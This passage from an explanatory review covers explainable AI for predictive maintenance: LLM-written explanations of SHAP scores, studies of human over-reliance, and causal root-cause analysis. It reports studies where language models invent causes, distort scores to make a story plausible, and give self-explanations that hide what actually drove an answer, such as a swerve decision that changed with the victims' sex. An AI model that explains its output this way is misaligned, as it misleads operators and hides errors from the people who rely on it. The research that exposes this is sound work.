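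Cartocci and colleagues did not measure how quickly or accurately the controllers resolved conflicts, or how many errors they made, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A lower workload is hard to interpret without those figures. Controllers may work less hard because the display gave them information they needed, or because they have stopped checking, as some people did with the chocolate. To tell which, researchers could include some poor solutions among the good ones and count how many the controllers reject with each display.

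## Written explanations generated by language models

Anyone who reads a bar chart or a heatmap still has to work out what it means for the machine. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* points out that turning a SHAP chart into a decision to replace a cutting tool takes expertise that a machining shop may not have. Developers have therefore started using large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to explain the scores in prose.

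### From scores to sentences

For the pump alarm, the work has six steps:

1. The pump model predicts a failure risk of 0.60.
2. SHAP gives vibration a score of 0.30 and temperature a score of 0.20. If the model has many inputs, software keeps only the largest scores.
3. A developer adds context, such as what each sensor measures, in which unit, and what readings are usual.
4. Software combines the prediction, the scores and the context with writing instructions. The result is the prompt, the text that the language model receives.
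5. The language model writes the explanation.
6. Software or a person compares the explanation with the scores.

*ContextualSHAP* reports that without the context in step 3, ChatGPT often produced inaccurate or misleading summaries of SHAP results. It also sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the individual case. The ContextualSHAP software therefore gives ChatGPT plain names for the inputs, the purpose of the model, and definitions of the symbols on the chart. It also lets the developer specify the language and whether the reader is an expert. A request took about 15 seconds, which is fine for a technician preparing a visit but slow for an operator facing an alarm.

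Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) introduced a version called XAIstories in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*. They prompted GPT-4 to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences, based on the highest scores and ending with a summary. The prompt also included whether the prediction had turned out to be correct, which is not yet known when an alarm sounds.

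Older systems only restated the scores in prose. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses "narrative" only for text that arranges the inputs into a story with causes and effects. The scores contain no information about causes inside the pump, so any such causes in the story must come from another source. The table shows an invented explanation of the pump alarm, sentence by sentence.

| Sentence in the explanation | Where it comes from |
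|---|---|
| The risk of failure within a day is 60%, compared with 10% at normal readings. | The pump model's output and the reference |
| High vibration added 30 percentage points and high temperature added 20. | The SHAP scores |
| Vibration is 7.1 mm/s, and its average is 2.8 mm/s. | The sensor data in the prompt |
| Vibration and heat together usually mean that a bearing is wearing out. | Added by the language model |
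| Someone should inspect the bearing before the next shift. | Added by the language model |

A technician will probably care most about the last two sentences, but neither follows from the numbers. Shown on a screen without the right-hand column, all five sentences would look equally well founded.

Developers often ask language models to add assumptions that go beyond the data. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) told the model to suggest briefly why each input might have mattered, and they call these suggestions assumptions. A sample text from *ContextualSHAP* links a patient's high level of a liver enzyme to possible alcohol use, although the data contained only laboratory results and demographic details. Martens and colleagues surveyed 36 data scientists, and five objected to unsupported assumptions, including one who called it "postulating beyond the facts".

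The text can also contain basic factual errors. In one example from Martens and colleagues, it says a loan applicant lives in their own house, but the table above it lists the applicant's housing as "rent".

### Checking the text against the numbers

Such mistakes are fairly easy to catch automatically. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had a second language model read each explanation and extract every input's rank, whether it raised or lowered the prediction, its value and any assumption about it. Software then compared the first three with the original table. In a trial, the check flagged all 60 texts the researchers had generated from scrambled scores. It also flagged eight of 60 texts written by people, seven of which did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording.

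With detailed instructions, four language models gave the right direction for at least 96% of inputs, about as often as the human writers. With a short prompt, they did so for 77% to 92%. *Explingo* (2024) combines a Narrator that writes the text and a Grader that scores its quality in one system.

A further experiment is more worrying for anyone who wants to find model errors. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order and direction of the scores before giving them to the language models, so an accurate text would have contained absurdities, such as a football team's goals reducing its chance of having the man of the match. Depending on the language model, 15% to 31% of the directions in the texts matched the original scores instead, whereas ordinary mistakes would have accounted for about 4%. The researchers suspect that the language models were making the story more plausible.

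Suppose the pump model has learned that a very hot bearing lowers the risk. A developer needs to see this odd result. If the language model writes that the heat raised the risk, the explanation will seem sensible and the pump model's error will stay hidden. Comparing the explanation with the scores would reveal that the language model reversed the effect, so step 6 should be required.

The comparison can't test the assumptions, because the table contains nothing to compare them with. The researchers tried perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a sentence is according to a language model. It rose for 42 of 47 assumptions that they had deliberately made less reasonable. But it did not rise consistently in the texts generated from reversed scores, and for two of the four language models it fell. Even a reliable version would measure only whether worn bearings are a common cause of vibration and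 heat, not whether this pump has a worn bearing.

### What readers gain from text

Martens and colleagues asked 68 people questions about loan decisions. Each person answered every question twice, once with a SHAP chart and once with a generated text, about a different applicant each time. The table shows the share of correct answers. For the last question, which has no correct answer, it shows the share of people who made the same decision as the model.

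| Question | Chart | Text | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary explains the decision best? | 33.8% | 83.8% | below 0.001 |
| How would changes in two inputs affect it? | 48.5% | 64.7% | 0.029 |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 61.7% | 67.6% | 0.237 |
| Would you grant the loan? | 44.1% | 44.1% | 0.500 |

The gain on the first question is large and fits the trouble people had with charts in other studies. But the prompt asked for a summary at the end of every text, so some participants may have recognised that summary among the answers. A technician would still benefit from knowing at once what the model had responded to. The text did not bring participants' own decisions closer to the model's, and they took about 11% longer to answer when they had it.

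The results on preferences were clearer. In a separate survey, 66 people without data science training found the text convincing in 93.2% of cases. Among the data scientists, 91.7% thought it would make a general audience more confident in their understanding, but only 38.9% said it made them more confident in their own.

But a text's persuasiveness is a poor indicator of its accuracy. In another survey, 82 people explained why software had misclassified an image, for example a lighthouse as a missile, and then read a generated explanation. When the language model had information about which part of the image had affected the result, participants found its text at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. Without that information, the model had to guess, and the figure was still 66.8%.

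The evaluation of *ContextualSHAP* had only seven participants. They rated understandability on a scale from 1 to 5. The five laypeople gave the chart alone an average of 1.55, the chart with generic text 2.64, and the chart with tailored text 3.28. The two doctors gave the same three versions 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2, and wanted the text to be short. If technicians know their subject as the doctors do, they may need less text than developers expect.

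#### Text in power stations and ore mills

An industrial system can also produce text without a language model. In *A Case-study Led Investigation of Explainable AI (XAI) to Support Deployment* (2022), Amin, Brown and colleagues used fixed rules to turn SHAP charts into sentences, with data from pumps at a nuclear power station. For each input, the software checks whether the reading is above or below its average and whether its SHAP score is positive or negative, then fills in a sentence such as "vibration is high and pushes the prediction higher". Software of this kind can't invent a false cause, such as a worn bearing, because it can't suggest causes at all. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't connect the scores to physical causes.

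Fixed rules can also produce confusing text. One explanation for a pump gearbox describes the current vibration as low and as raising the predicted vibration, although in the model as a whole high readings raise it. The rule may have compared the reading with a different average from the one SHAP used as its reference, which a technician would have no way of knowing.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Amin (2026) returned to a case from the 2022 work, wear in the thrust bearings of feed-water pumps, and added pictures to the text. The software marks the explanation on a pump curve, a graph of flow against pressure that pump engineers already use to see whether a pump is running efficiently. Condition monitoring specialists had too little time to take part in a trial, so Amin checked the explanations against established engineering rules. This check can find explanations that conflict with how pumps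 work, but it doesn't test whether anyone understands them better.

For the ore-crushing rolls, Darm and colleagues used GPT-5 with a prompt that combined the scores with background on how the rolls work. The recommended settings came from separate optimisation software, so the language model only had to explain them. The three experts who commented found the texts helpful and accurate. One couldn't follow a section on the meaning of SHAP values, so the researchers removed the raw scores and put a one-sentence summary first. This makes the text easier to read but harder to check. A link to the scores would help the few readers who want them.

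### Five experiments with language models as judges

Most of this evidence concerns whether people like or understand the text. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether such text improves judgements about a prediction, using forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote an explanation for 60 forecasts. The same two models, rather than people, then read the explanations and made 2,730 judgements in five experiments, with instructions to act as readers who knew little about statistics.

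The table shows how often the judges were right. They always had the inputs and the SHAP scores, whether or not they also had the text. The last two rows come from the same experiment.

| Task | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a placebo text as a further comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo 45.8%) |
| Predict the effect of changing three inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
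| Estimate the error after studying five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a forecast from normal inputs as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Flag a forecast from distorted inputs as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the improvements was statistically significant. The task in the first two experiments may have been too hard for the judges. They had to sort forecasts into four classes by size of error, and 29 of the 60 forecasts belonged to the same class. A judge who always picked that class would have scored 48.3%, more than the language models scored under any condition. The results therefore show little about how much text could help readers with a task they are able to perform.

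The placebo was an explanation written for a different week. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.81 without text, 3.95 with the right text and 3.90 with the placebo. The increase was significant for the right text (p = 0.002) and just short of significant for the placebo (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. The results fit this conclusion, but the effect is small, and in the first experiment the text did not significantly raise confidence beyond the increase from the scores and accuracy figures.

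The final experiment showed most clearly that written explanations can make unreliable forecasts harder to spot. The researchers replaced the previous weeks' consumption with extreme values, abnormally low in the cold season and high in the warm season, and ran the forecasting model again. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without the text and 15% with it (p = 0.0003). The texts described the scores accurately but presented the abnormal inputs as normal. At the pump, the equivalent would be a fluent explanation of how temperature had raised the risk when the temperature sensor had actually worked loose.

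In one of the printed texts, this reassurance came from a prompt that asked the language model to tell readers how much confidence to place in the forecast. For one week in November 2009, GPT-4o wrote that they could "reasonably trust the prediction" and allow a margin of 25 kilowatt-hours, but the forecast was nearly 33 kilowatt-hours too low. The advice was based on the forecasting model's average accuracy, which doesn't show whether a particular forecast is sound. Lukassen and colleagues suggest placing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the text. A plant could do this by simply checking each reading against its historical range.

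It is unclear how far this applies to technicians. Lukassen and colleagues think the harm might be greater among people than among language models, because people may be more easily impressed by fluent prose. But a technician who can't read a table of SHAP scores has more to gain from a paraphrase than a language model, which can already read the table and so gains little.

### An experiment with people

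Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 online participants for *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Each participant made 20 decisions about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction, and the others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

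The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44). Participants who read the neutral text followed the prediction more often than those who saw no text (p = 0.03), and the mildly persuasive text had a similar but weaker effect (p just under 0.09). The extremely persuasive text slowed participants down but did not clearly increase reliance, perhaps because they found it exaggerated.

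An unplanned follow-up analysis suggests why accuracy stayed the same. With the explanations, people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. They were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw only the prediction. Text with this effect would reduce a technician's under-reliance on the system but increase over-reliance. In a trial that measured only agreement with the system, both changes would look like success.

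This is better evidence about human readers than the electricity experiments provide, though the tasks were unfamiliar and took seconds, and participants could not inspect anything for themselves. The explanations were also of a different kind, because GPT-4o made the predictions itself and then gave its own reasons for them, without SHAP scores.

### When a language model explains its own answer

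The written explanation for the pump describes the output of a separate model, and anyone can check it against the scores for that model. If a plant instead gave the readings to a language model and asked whether the pump would fail, the same system would produce both the answer and the reasons. Those reasons might match the pump explanation word for word, but there would be no table of scores to check them against.

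A language model's explanation of its answer can help people predict its other answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on questions about subjects such as heart disease and staff turnover. Other language models tried to predict how each one would answer a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the wrong predictions, depending on the model. They also helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain some information specific to the model that wrote them.

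For the larger models that the researchers list, however, between about 6% and 9% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, even though its explanation hadn't mentioned the victims' sex.

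A larger model may not solve this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), language models had to propose a change to the input that would alter their own answer. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point rise in how often the change worked. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in two families of open models, but found no clear trend among the commercial ones.

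A developer can check explanations for omissions without access to the model's internal calculations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test that adds a single detail to the input, such as the word "secretly" in a sentence about someone staying late at work to finish a colleague's report. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the detail, the explanation has omitted something that affected the answer. For the pump, a developer could add the name of the technician on duty to the maintenance log and see whether the diagnosis changed. The name should make no difference, and if it did, the written explanation probably wouldn't mention it.

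## When an explanation helps a person catch a wrong decision

The pump alarm is either right or wrong, and the operator either follows it or overrules it. That makes four possible outcomes.

| | Operator follows the alarm | Operator overrules the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm is right | Correct: a technician repairs the pump in time | Under-reliance: the pump breaks down |
| Alarm is wrong | Over-reliance: a healthy pump stops | Correct: the healthy pump keeps running |

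The system can also be wrong when it raises no alarm. An operator who assumes a failing pump is healthy because there was no alarm is over-relying on the system too.

An explanation can increase the number of correct decisions without helping anyone catch a mistake. Suppose 80 out of 100 alarms are right, and operators follow 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so they decide correctly 74 times. If a new chart makes them ten percentage points more likely to follow any alarm, they decide correctly 80 times, but their over-reliance also increases because they now follow 60% of the wrong alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends always measuring both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone.

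Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by outcome. Two pumps may have identical readings and alarms, yet one fails and the other runs for another year. Judged by outcome, an operator who followed both alarms relied on the system correctly once and over-relied on it once, even though the operator could not have told the cases apart. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the operator followed the system when it was likely to do better than the operator would. This is fairer to an individual operator, but it requires good estimates of how accurate the system and the operator each are. Over many decisions, the four outcomes still show whether an explanation helps.

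### How much explanations add on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 33 studies of classification tasks from 27 articles. It compares people who saw an AI's answer with an explanation to people who saw only the answer, and to people who had no support.

The measure was Hedges' g, a standardised difference between two groups:

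$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the two groups' average shares of correct decisions, $s$ is the standard deviation within the groups, and $N$ is the total number of participants. The bracket corrects for small samples, lowering the result by about 4% with 20 participants. If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of about five points.

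| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanation against AI answer only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| The same, attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
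| The same, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The 0.52 includes the benefit of the AI's answer. The explanation accounts for only about 0.09, which is less than one percentage point in the example above. Even this may be too high, because studies at greater risk of bias reported larger benefits. A study was at greater risk if, for instance, its researchers dropped participants after assigning them to groups or did not describe how they assigned them. Without the four studies at high risk, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06).

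Attribution was the only type of explanation with a statistically significant effect of its own. But the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49), so these results don't give a plant good reason to choose one type over another.

They also come from tasks that have little in common with running a pump. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or borrowers would repay, and picked out fake hotel reviews, poisonous mushrooms and rotten strawberries. One article included people with medical training, but Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Recommendations* that most experiments on AI advice give simple, artificial tasks to laypeople. Haag's analysis also leaves out decision times and numerical estimates, such as a component's remaining life.

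*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a newer meta-analysis, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61), and the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this second result exploratory. It compares different experiments, so something else about them may have caused the difference. Haag's comparison with people who saw only the answer is better evidence of what an explanation adds.

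Vaccaro and colleagues also had 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone. On average, people working with AI did worse than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (−0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This leaves plenty of room for explanations that help people decide when to overrule the AI.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

Some explanations help much more than average, such as the heatmap that raised accuracy by 7.7 points at the Siemens factory. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps with a decision only if it makes the answer easier to verify, and that most don't help because they describe how the model arrived at the answer instead.

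Suppose software reports that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If the software draws the route, they can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Similarly, a sentence from a trusted source lets them check an answer about where Albert Einstein was born.

Highlighted words in a film review are less useful. In Fok and Weld's example, the software wrongly classes a review as positive. The reviewer praises the special effects at first but ends by calling the film terrible. Someone who sees only the highlighted praise has a believable reason for a wrong answer. The pump's scores have the same weakness, because high vibration is a believable reason for an alarm whether or not the pump is about to fail.

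A bad explanation can also accompany a right answer. People may then reject the answer, as many did in the chocolate experiments when the frame was around an intact bar. Even if they don't, they have to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves them no time.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the 24 where the explanation did not allow this, people with AI beat both only three times, and in those three they also did so when no explanation was given. The split is clear, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies had been published, which is a weaker test than a prediction made before the experiments.

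Verification can also work in only one direction. A route that crosses a wall is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. If an explanation sends a technician to look for a leaking seal, a leak supports the alarm, but a dry seal doesn't prove that the pump is healthy. Nobody can fully verify a forecast that a pump will fail within a day until the day is over, but the technician can verify the evidence for it, for example by measuring the vibration with a handheld meter.

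Under this theory, an operator has less need for an explanation that describes the model accurately. If a screen leads someone to a real leak, finding it is useful regardless of what the model responded to. A developer who wants to correct the model still needs an accurate account of what affected its output.

#### When people bother to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects people's reliance on it. In five studies with 731 online participants, people had to choose which of four exits was the correct way out of a maze. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. When it was wrong, the route it highlighted passed through a wall.

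In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, and an unplanned analysis found that it also improved accuracy. Tracing the route saves much more work in a maze that large, because solving it takes a lot of effort. Written directions for the same route, such as "left, up, right", did not help because they were too laborious to follow.

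People also checked more when they had more to gain. Over-reliance was lower when a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus than when it earned a one-cent bonus.

In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer if the mistake is obvious, but software that can detect such a mistake could discard the answer itself. Real explanations are also less helpful than these simulated ones, because a wrong pump alarm doesn't always come with a visible flaw.

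The same reasoning works with money. A check that reliably catches errors is worth making when

$$p \times C > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the system is wrong, $C$ is the cost of following it when it is wrong, and $c$ is the cost of the check. Suppose one pump alarm in five is false and an unnecessary shutdown costs €5,000. Following every alarm without checking then wastes an average of €1,000 per alarm. A full vibration survey by an outside specialist costs €1,500, so it isn't worth ordering one each time. But if the explanation identifies one bearing that a technician can test for €200, checking becomes worthwhile. If that test catches only half of the false alarms, it still saves an average of €500.

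If a model is so accurate that only one alarm in 100 is false, the average loss falls to €50, which is less than the €200 test costs. Operators then have a good reason to stop checking, and they will miss the rare false alarm. An explanation can change this only by making the check even cheaper.

### Making people decide before they see the answer

Designers can also make people think about the case before they see the system's recommendation. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt hasty judgements.

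In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's suggestions with 199 online participants. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a photographed meal and choose a replacement. In one version, people made a decision, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows the results for finding the ingredient.

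| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Their overall accuracy did not improve. Judging from the averages, their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, so under-reliance probably increased. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people decide first over making them wait.

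Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. As with the loan charts, trust is therefore a poor guide for choosing a design.

The benefit may not carry over to other kinds of work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

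Zhang and colleagues point out another drawback, that people get no help while they make their first decision. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) adds that the explanation they get afterwards still covers only the system's own recommendation. A technician who suspects a loose temperature sensor would learn why the model predicts a failure, but would get no evidence about whether the sensor is loose.

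Zhang and colleagues built a system that marks possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, during normal flight, so that pilots already know their options if they have to divert. In a test with 32 professional pilots, these hints helped the pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and combining them with recommendations in an emergency led to faster decisions. A similarly unobtrusive display for the pump might mark readings that are drifting towards their limits.

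A plant should probably decide where to use a forcing design based on how much time people have to act. When the pump alarm sounds, a forced 30-second wait could cause damage. A technician preparing a repair has time to write down a suspected fault before seeing the system's suggestion, and a planner has even more time.

### What a sound trial with operators needs

Explanations are rarely tested with people in any way. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 128 of them, or 0.7%, tested an explanation with people. This is probably an undercount, because the search found user studies only if the title or abstract contained certain phrases, such as "user evaluation". An earlier survey that Suh and colleagues cite found that one in five papers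 from leading conferences included tests with users. But even if the search missed nine out of ten user studies, the share would be only 7%.

Many of the tests were also weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some studies had only two or three experts. Some only asked participants whether they found the system explainable.

A trial at a plant would need at least three groups, and preferably a fourth that works without the system.

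| What the group sees | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| Alarm only | The baseline for measuring what an explanation adds |
| Alarm and its explanation | The full effect of the explanation |
| Alarm and a placebo explanation | How much of that effect comes from seeing any explanation at all |
| Sensor readings without the system | Whether the system helps in the first place |

The placebo could be a real explanation of a different alarm. In the electricity experiments by Lukassen and colleagues, a text about the wrong week raised confidence almost as much as a text about the right week. If operators do equally well with the placebo and the correct explanation, the explanation's content isn't helping them.

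The trial also needs enough wrong outputs, both missed faults and false alarms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in how often operators catch errors, each group would have to judge about 90 wrong outputs. In practice each group would need more, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. The hydraulic experiment in Toronto had only about half of the 90 per display.

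If only 5% of a plant's alarms are false, researchers would need 1,800 alarms per group to collect 90 wrong ones. They will therefore have to add errors, which may make operators more suspicious than usual. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose exercises that test whether staff recognise mistakes in AI advice. A plant could space out such drills to keep the error rate closer to normal, and run them on a simulator or with recorded alarms so that a wrong decision can't damage a pump.

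Participants should be the operators and technicians who will use the system. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited from online work platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants, so the usual experiments could underestimate what trained staff would gain. To prepare, researchers could follow Zhang and colleagues, who had four pilots review the scenarios before testing 32 others. After participants have used the system, researchers could also give them some cases without it, as in one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, to see whether they keep making its mistakes.

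Finally, researchers should check whether the repair succeeded. For a real fault, they could record whether the first repair fixed it, how long the pump was down and how many healthy parts technicians replaced. For a false alarm, success means leaving the pump alone and dealing with the cause, by refitting a loose sensor or reporting the model error to the developer. With recorded alarms, researchers can compare each proposed repair with the one that eventually worked. In live use, they would have to wait a few weeks to see whether the fault came back.

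## Finding the fault behind the highest-scoring sensors

Even if the operator is right to follow the pump alarm, the technician can still repair the wrong part. If the bearing is worn, the high vibration and temperature are both symptoms, and the technician has to trace them back to the bearing.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the pump's graph, arrows run from bearing wear to vibration and temperature, and from those two readings to the model's risk estimate. No sensor measures wear, so the model's estimate and any attribution are based only on the symptoms.

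Aiming a fan at the bearing housing would lower the risk estimate but leave the bearing worn, because the wear causes the heat. Heat can also break down the grease and speed up wear, so a fuller causal graph would have an arrow from temperature back to wear, but cooling still wouldn't restore the worn metal.

A symptom can even look more abnormal than its cause. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) gives a numerical example that can be applied to the pump, with load as the cause and bearing temperature as the effect. The load is 2 standard deviations above average, which adds 2 units to the temperature. Other influences add 1 more, so the temperature is 3 units above average. Because temperature normally varies more than load, those 3 units are about 2.1 standard deviations. A ranking by deviation would put temperature first,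 although the load accounts for two thirds of the rise.

Control systems can hide the cause of a fault. If a controller speeds up the pump to keep the flow constant, a clogged filter may show up only as a higher motor current. In *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 98 faults in water systems and building ventilation. In 53 cases, the 15 sensors with the largest rise did not include the true cause. In 43 of those, the cause's own signal had dropped, switched state or stayed the same instead of rising.

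### The smallest change that clears the alarm

A counterfactual explanation seems closer to a repair than a list of sensors, because it names something to change. The standard method looks for the smallest change in the inputs that flips the model's output:

$$x^{*} \in \arg\min_{x}\ \text{dist}(x, x^{F}) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x) \neq h(x^{F}),\ x \in \mathcal{P}$$

Here $x^{F}$ is the set of actual readings, $h$ is the model's decision whether to raise an alarm, and $\text{dist}$ measures how far the new readings are from the actual ones. $\mathcal{P}$ is an optional set of plausible readings, which keeps the search away from combinations that rarely occur.

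Suppose the pump alarm would clear if the temperature fell by ten degrees, a tenth of its usual range, or if the vibration fell by 3 mm/s, three tenths of its range. The formula selects the temperature because that change is smaller relative to its range, and the screen shows the technician that a bearing ten degrees cooler would not have set off the alarm. This is true of the model, but taken as advice it would lead the technician to cool the bearing with a fan, which would silence the alarm even if it were correct.

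The plausibility condition doesn't solve this. It might rule out a cool pump that vibrates strongly and yield lower proposed values for both readings, but lowering a reading directly would leave the fault in place.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that the formula treats every input as if it could change alone. In their loan example, a bank adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has saved $25,000, so the total is $200,000. According to a standard counterfactual, the applicant would need $5,000 more in savings or $25,000 more in salary. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, and the total reaches $225,000.

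Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action, and use a causal model to calculate everything that would follow from it:

$$A^{*} \in \arg\min_{A \in \mathcal{F}}\ \text{cost}(A; x^{F}) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x^{A}) \neq h(x^{F}),\quad x^{A} = \mathbb{F}_{A}(\mathbb{F}^{-1}(x^{F})),\ x^{A} \in \mathcal{P}$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of actions a person can carry out, and $\mathbb{F}$ is the set of equations that link causes to effects. The calculation works backwards from the actual readings to the background conditions of this case, changes the equations to include the action, and runs them forwards to get the new readings $x^{A}$. For 50 people whom a model had rated as credit risks, actions taken from ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than actions chosen with this calculation for one kind of model and 65% more for another, by a measure the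 researchers chose.

For the pump, the causal model would predict that a fan lowers the temperature but doesn't change the vibration, while a new bearing lowers both. This is better, but the search could still recommend the fan, because the formula only requires that the alarm clear and a fan is cheaper than a bearing.

Karimi and colleagues offer a way to prevent this, although they didn't design it for machines. They distinguish inputs that people can act on from inputs, such as a credit score, that can change only through their causes. A developer could put vibration and temperature in the second group, so that the search has to find an action that affects their causes. The causal model would also have to include bearing wear. But the method assumes that no unmeasured quantity affects several inputs at once, and bearing wear is unmeasured and affects both vibration and temperature.

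The causal model's equations are a further obstacle. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that Karimi's group later proved that, without the full causal model, including its equations, no method can guarantee that an action will work. With only the graph, a method can find actions that will probably work.

### What counterfactuals lead people to believe

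Nobody has to follow a counterfactual literally, and an experienced technician would probably dismiss the fan, but the wording may still affect what people think causes what. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* with 93 people recruited online. The participants advised a friend who wanted a higher salary, considering nine factors that included education, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. A penthouse is a likely result of a high salary, much as heat is a result of a worn bearing.

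One group heard nothing about AI. A second group learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict a salary below £30,000. The third group also read counterfactuals, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend each step to raise his salary.

People who read the counterfactuals recommended the steps more strongly than either other group (p < 0.001 for both comparisons). They did not consider the factors better predictors of salary than the group that saw only the prediction did (p = 0.36), so the counterfactuals seem to have affected beliefs about causes in particular. Education and job sector were exceptions, probably because people already believed these affect pay.

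The effect was small, but it appeared again when Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people. This time, some participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations describe those correlations, not causes. Their recommendations fell to about the level of those from people who had seen only the prediction.

A similar note under the pump's counterfactual would take almost no effort to add. Technicians know far more about bearings than these participants knew about AI, so they may need it less. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large in unfamiliar subjects, which is a reason to worry about new staff or a newly installed machine. But they measured advice in an imaginary case, and a note can't identify the real cause.

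### Tracing an outlier to a failed mechanism

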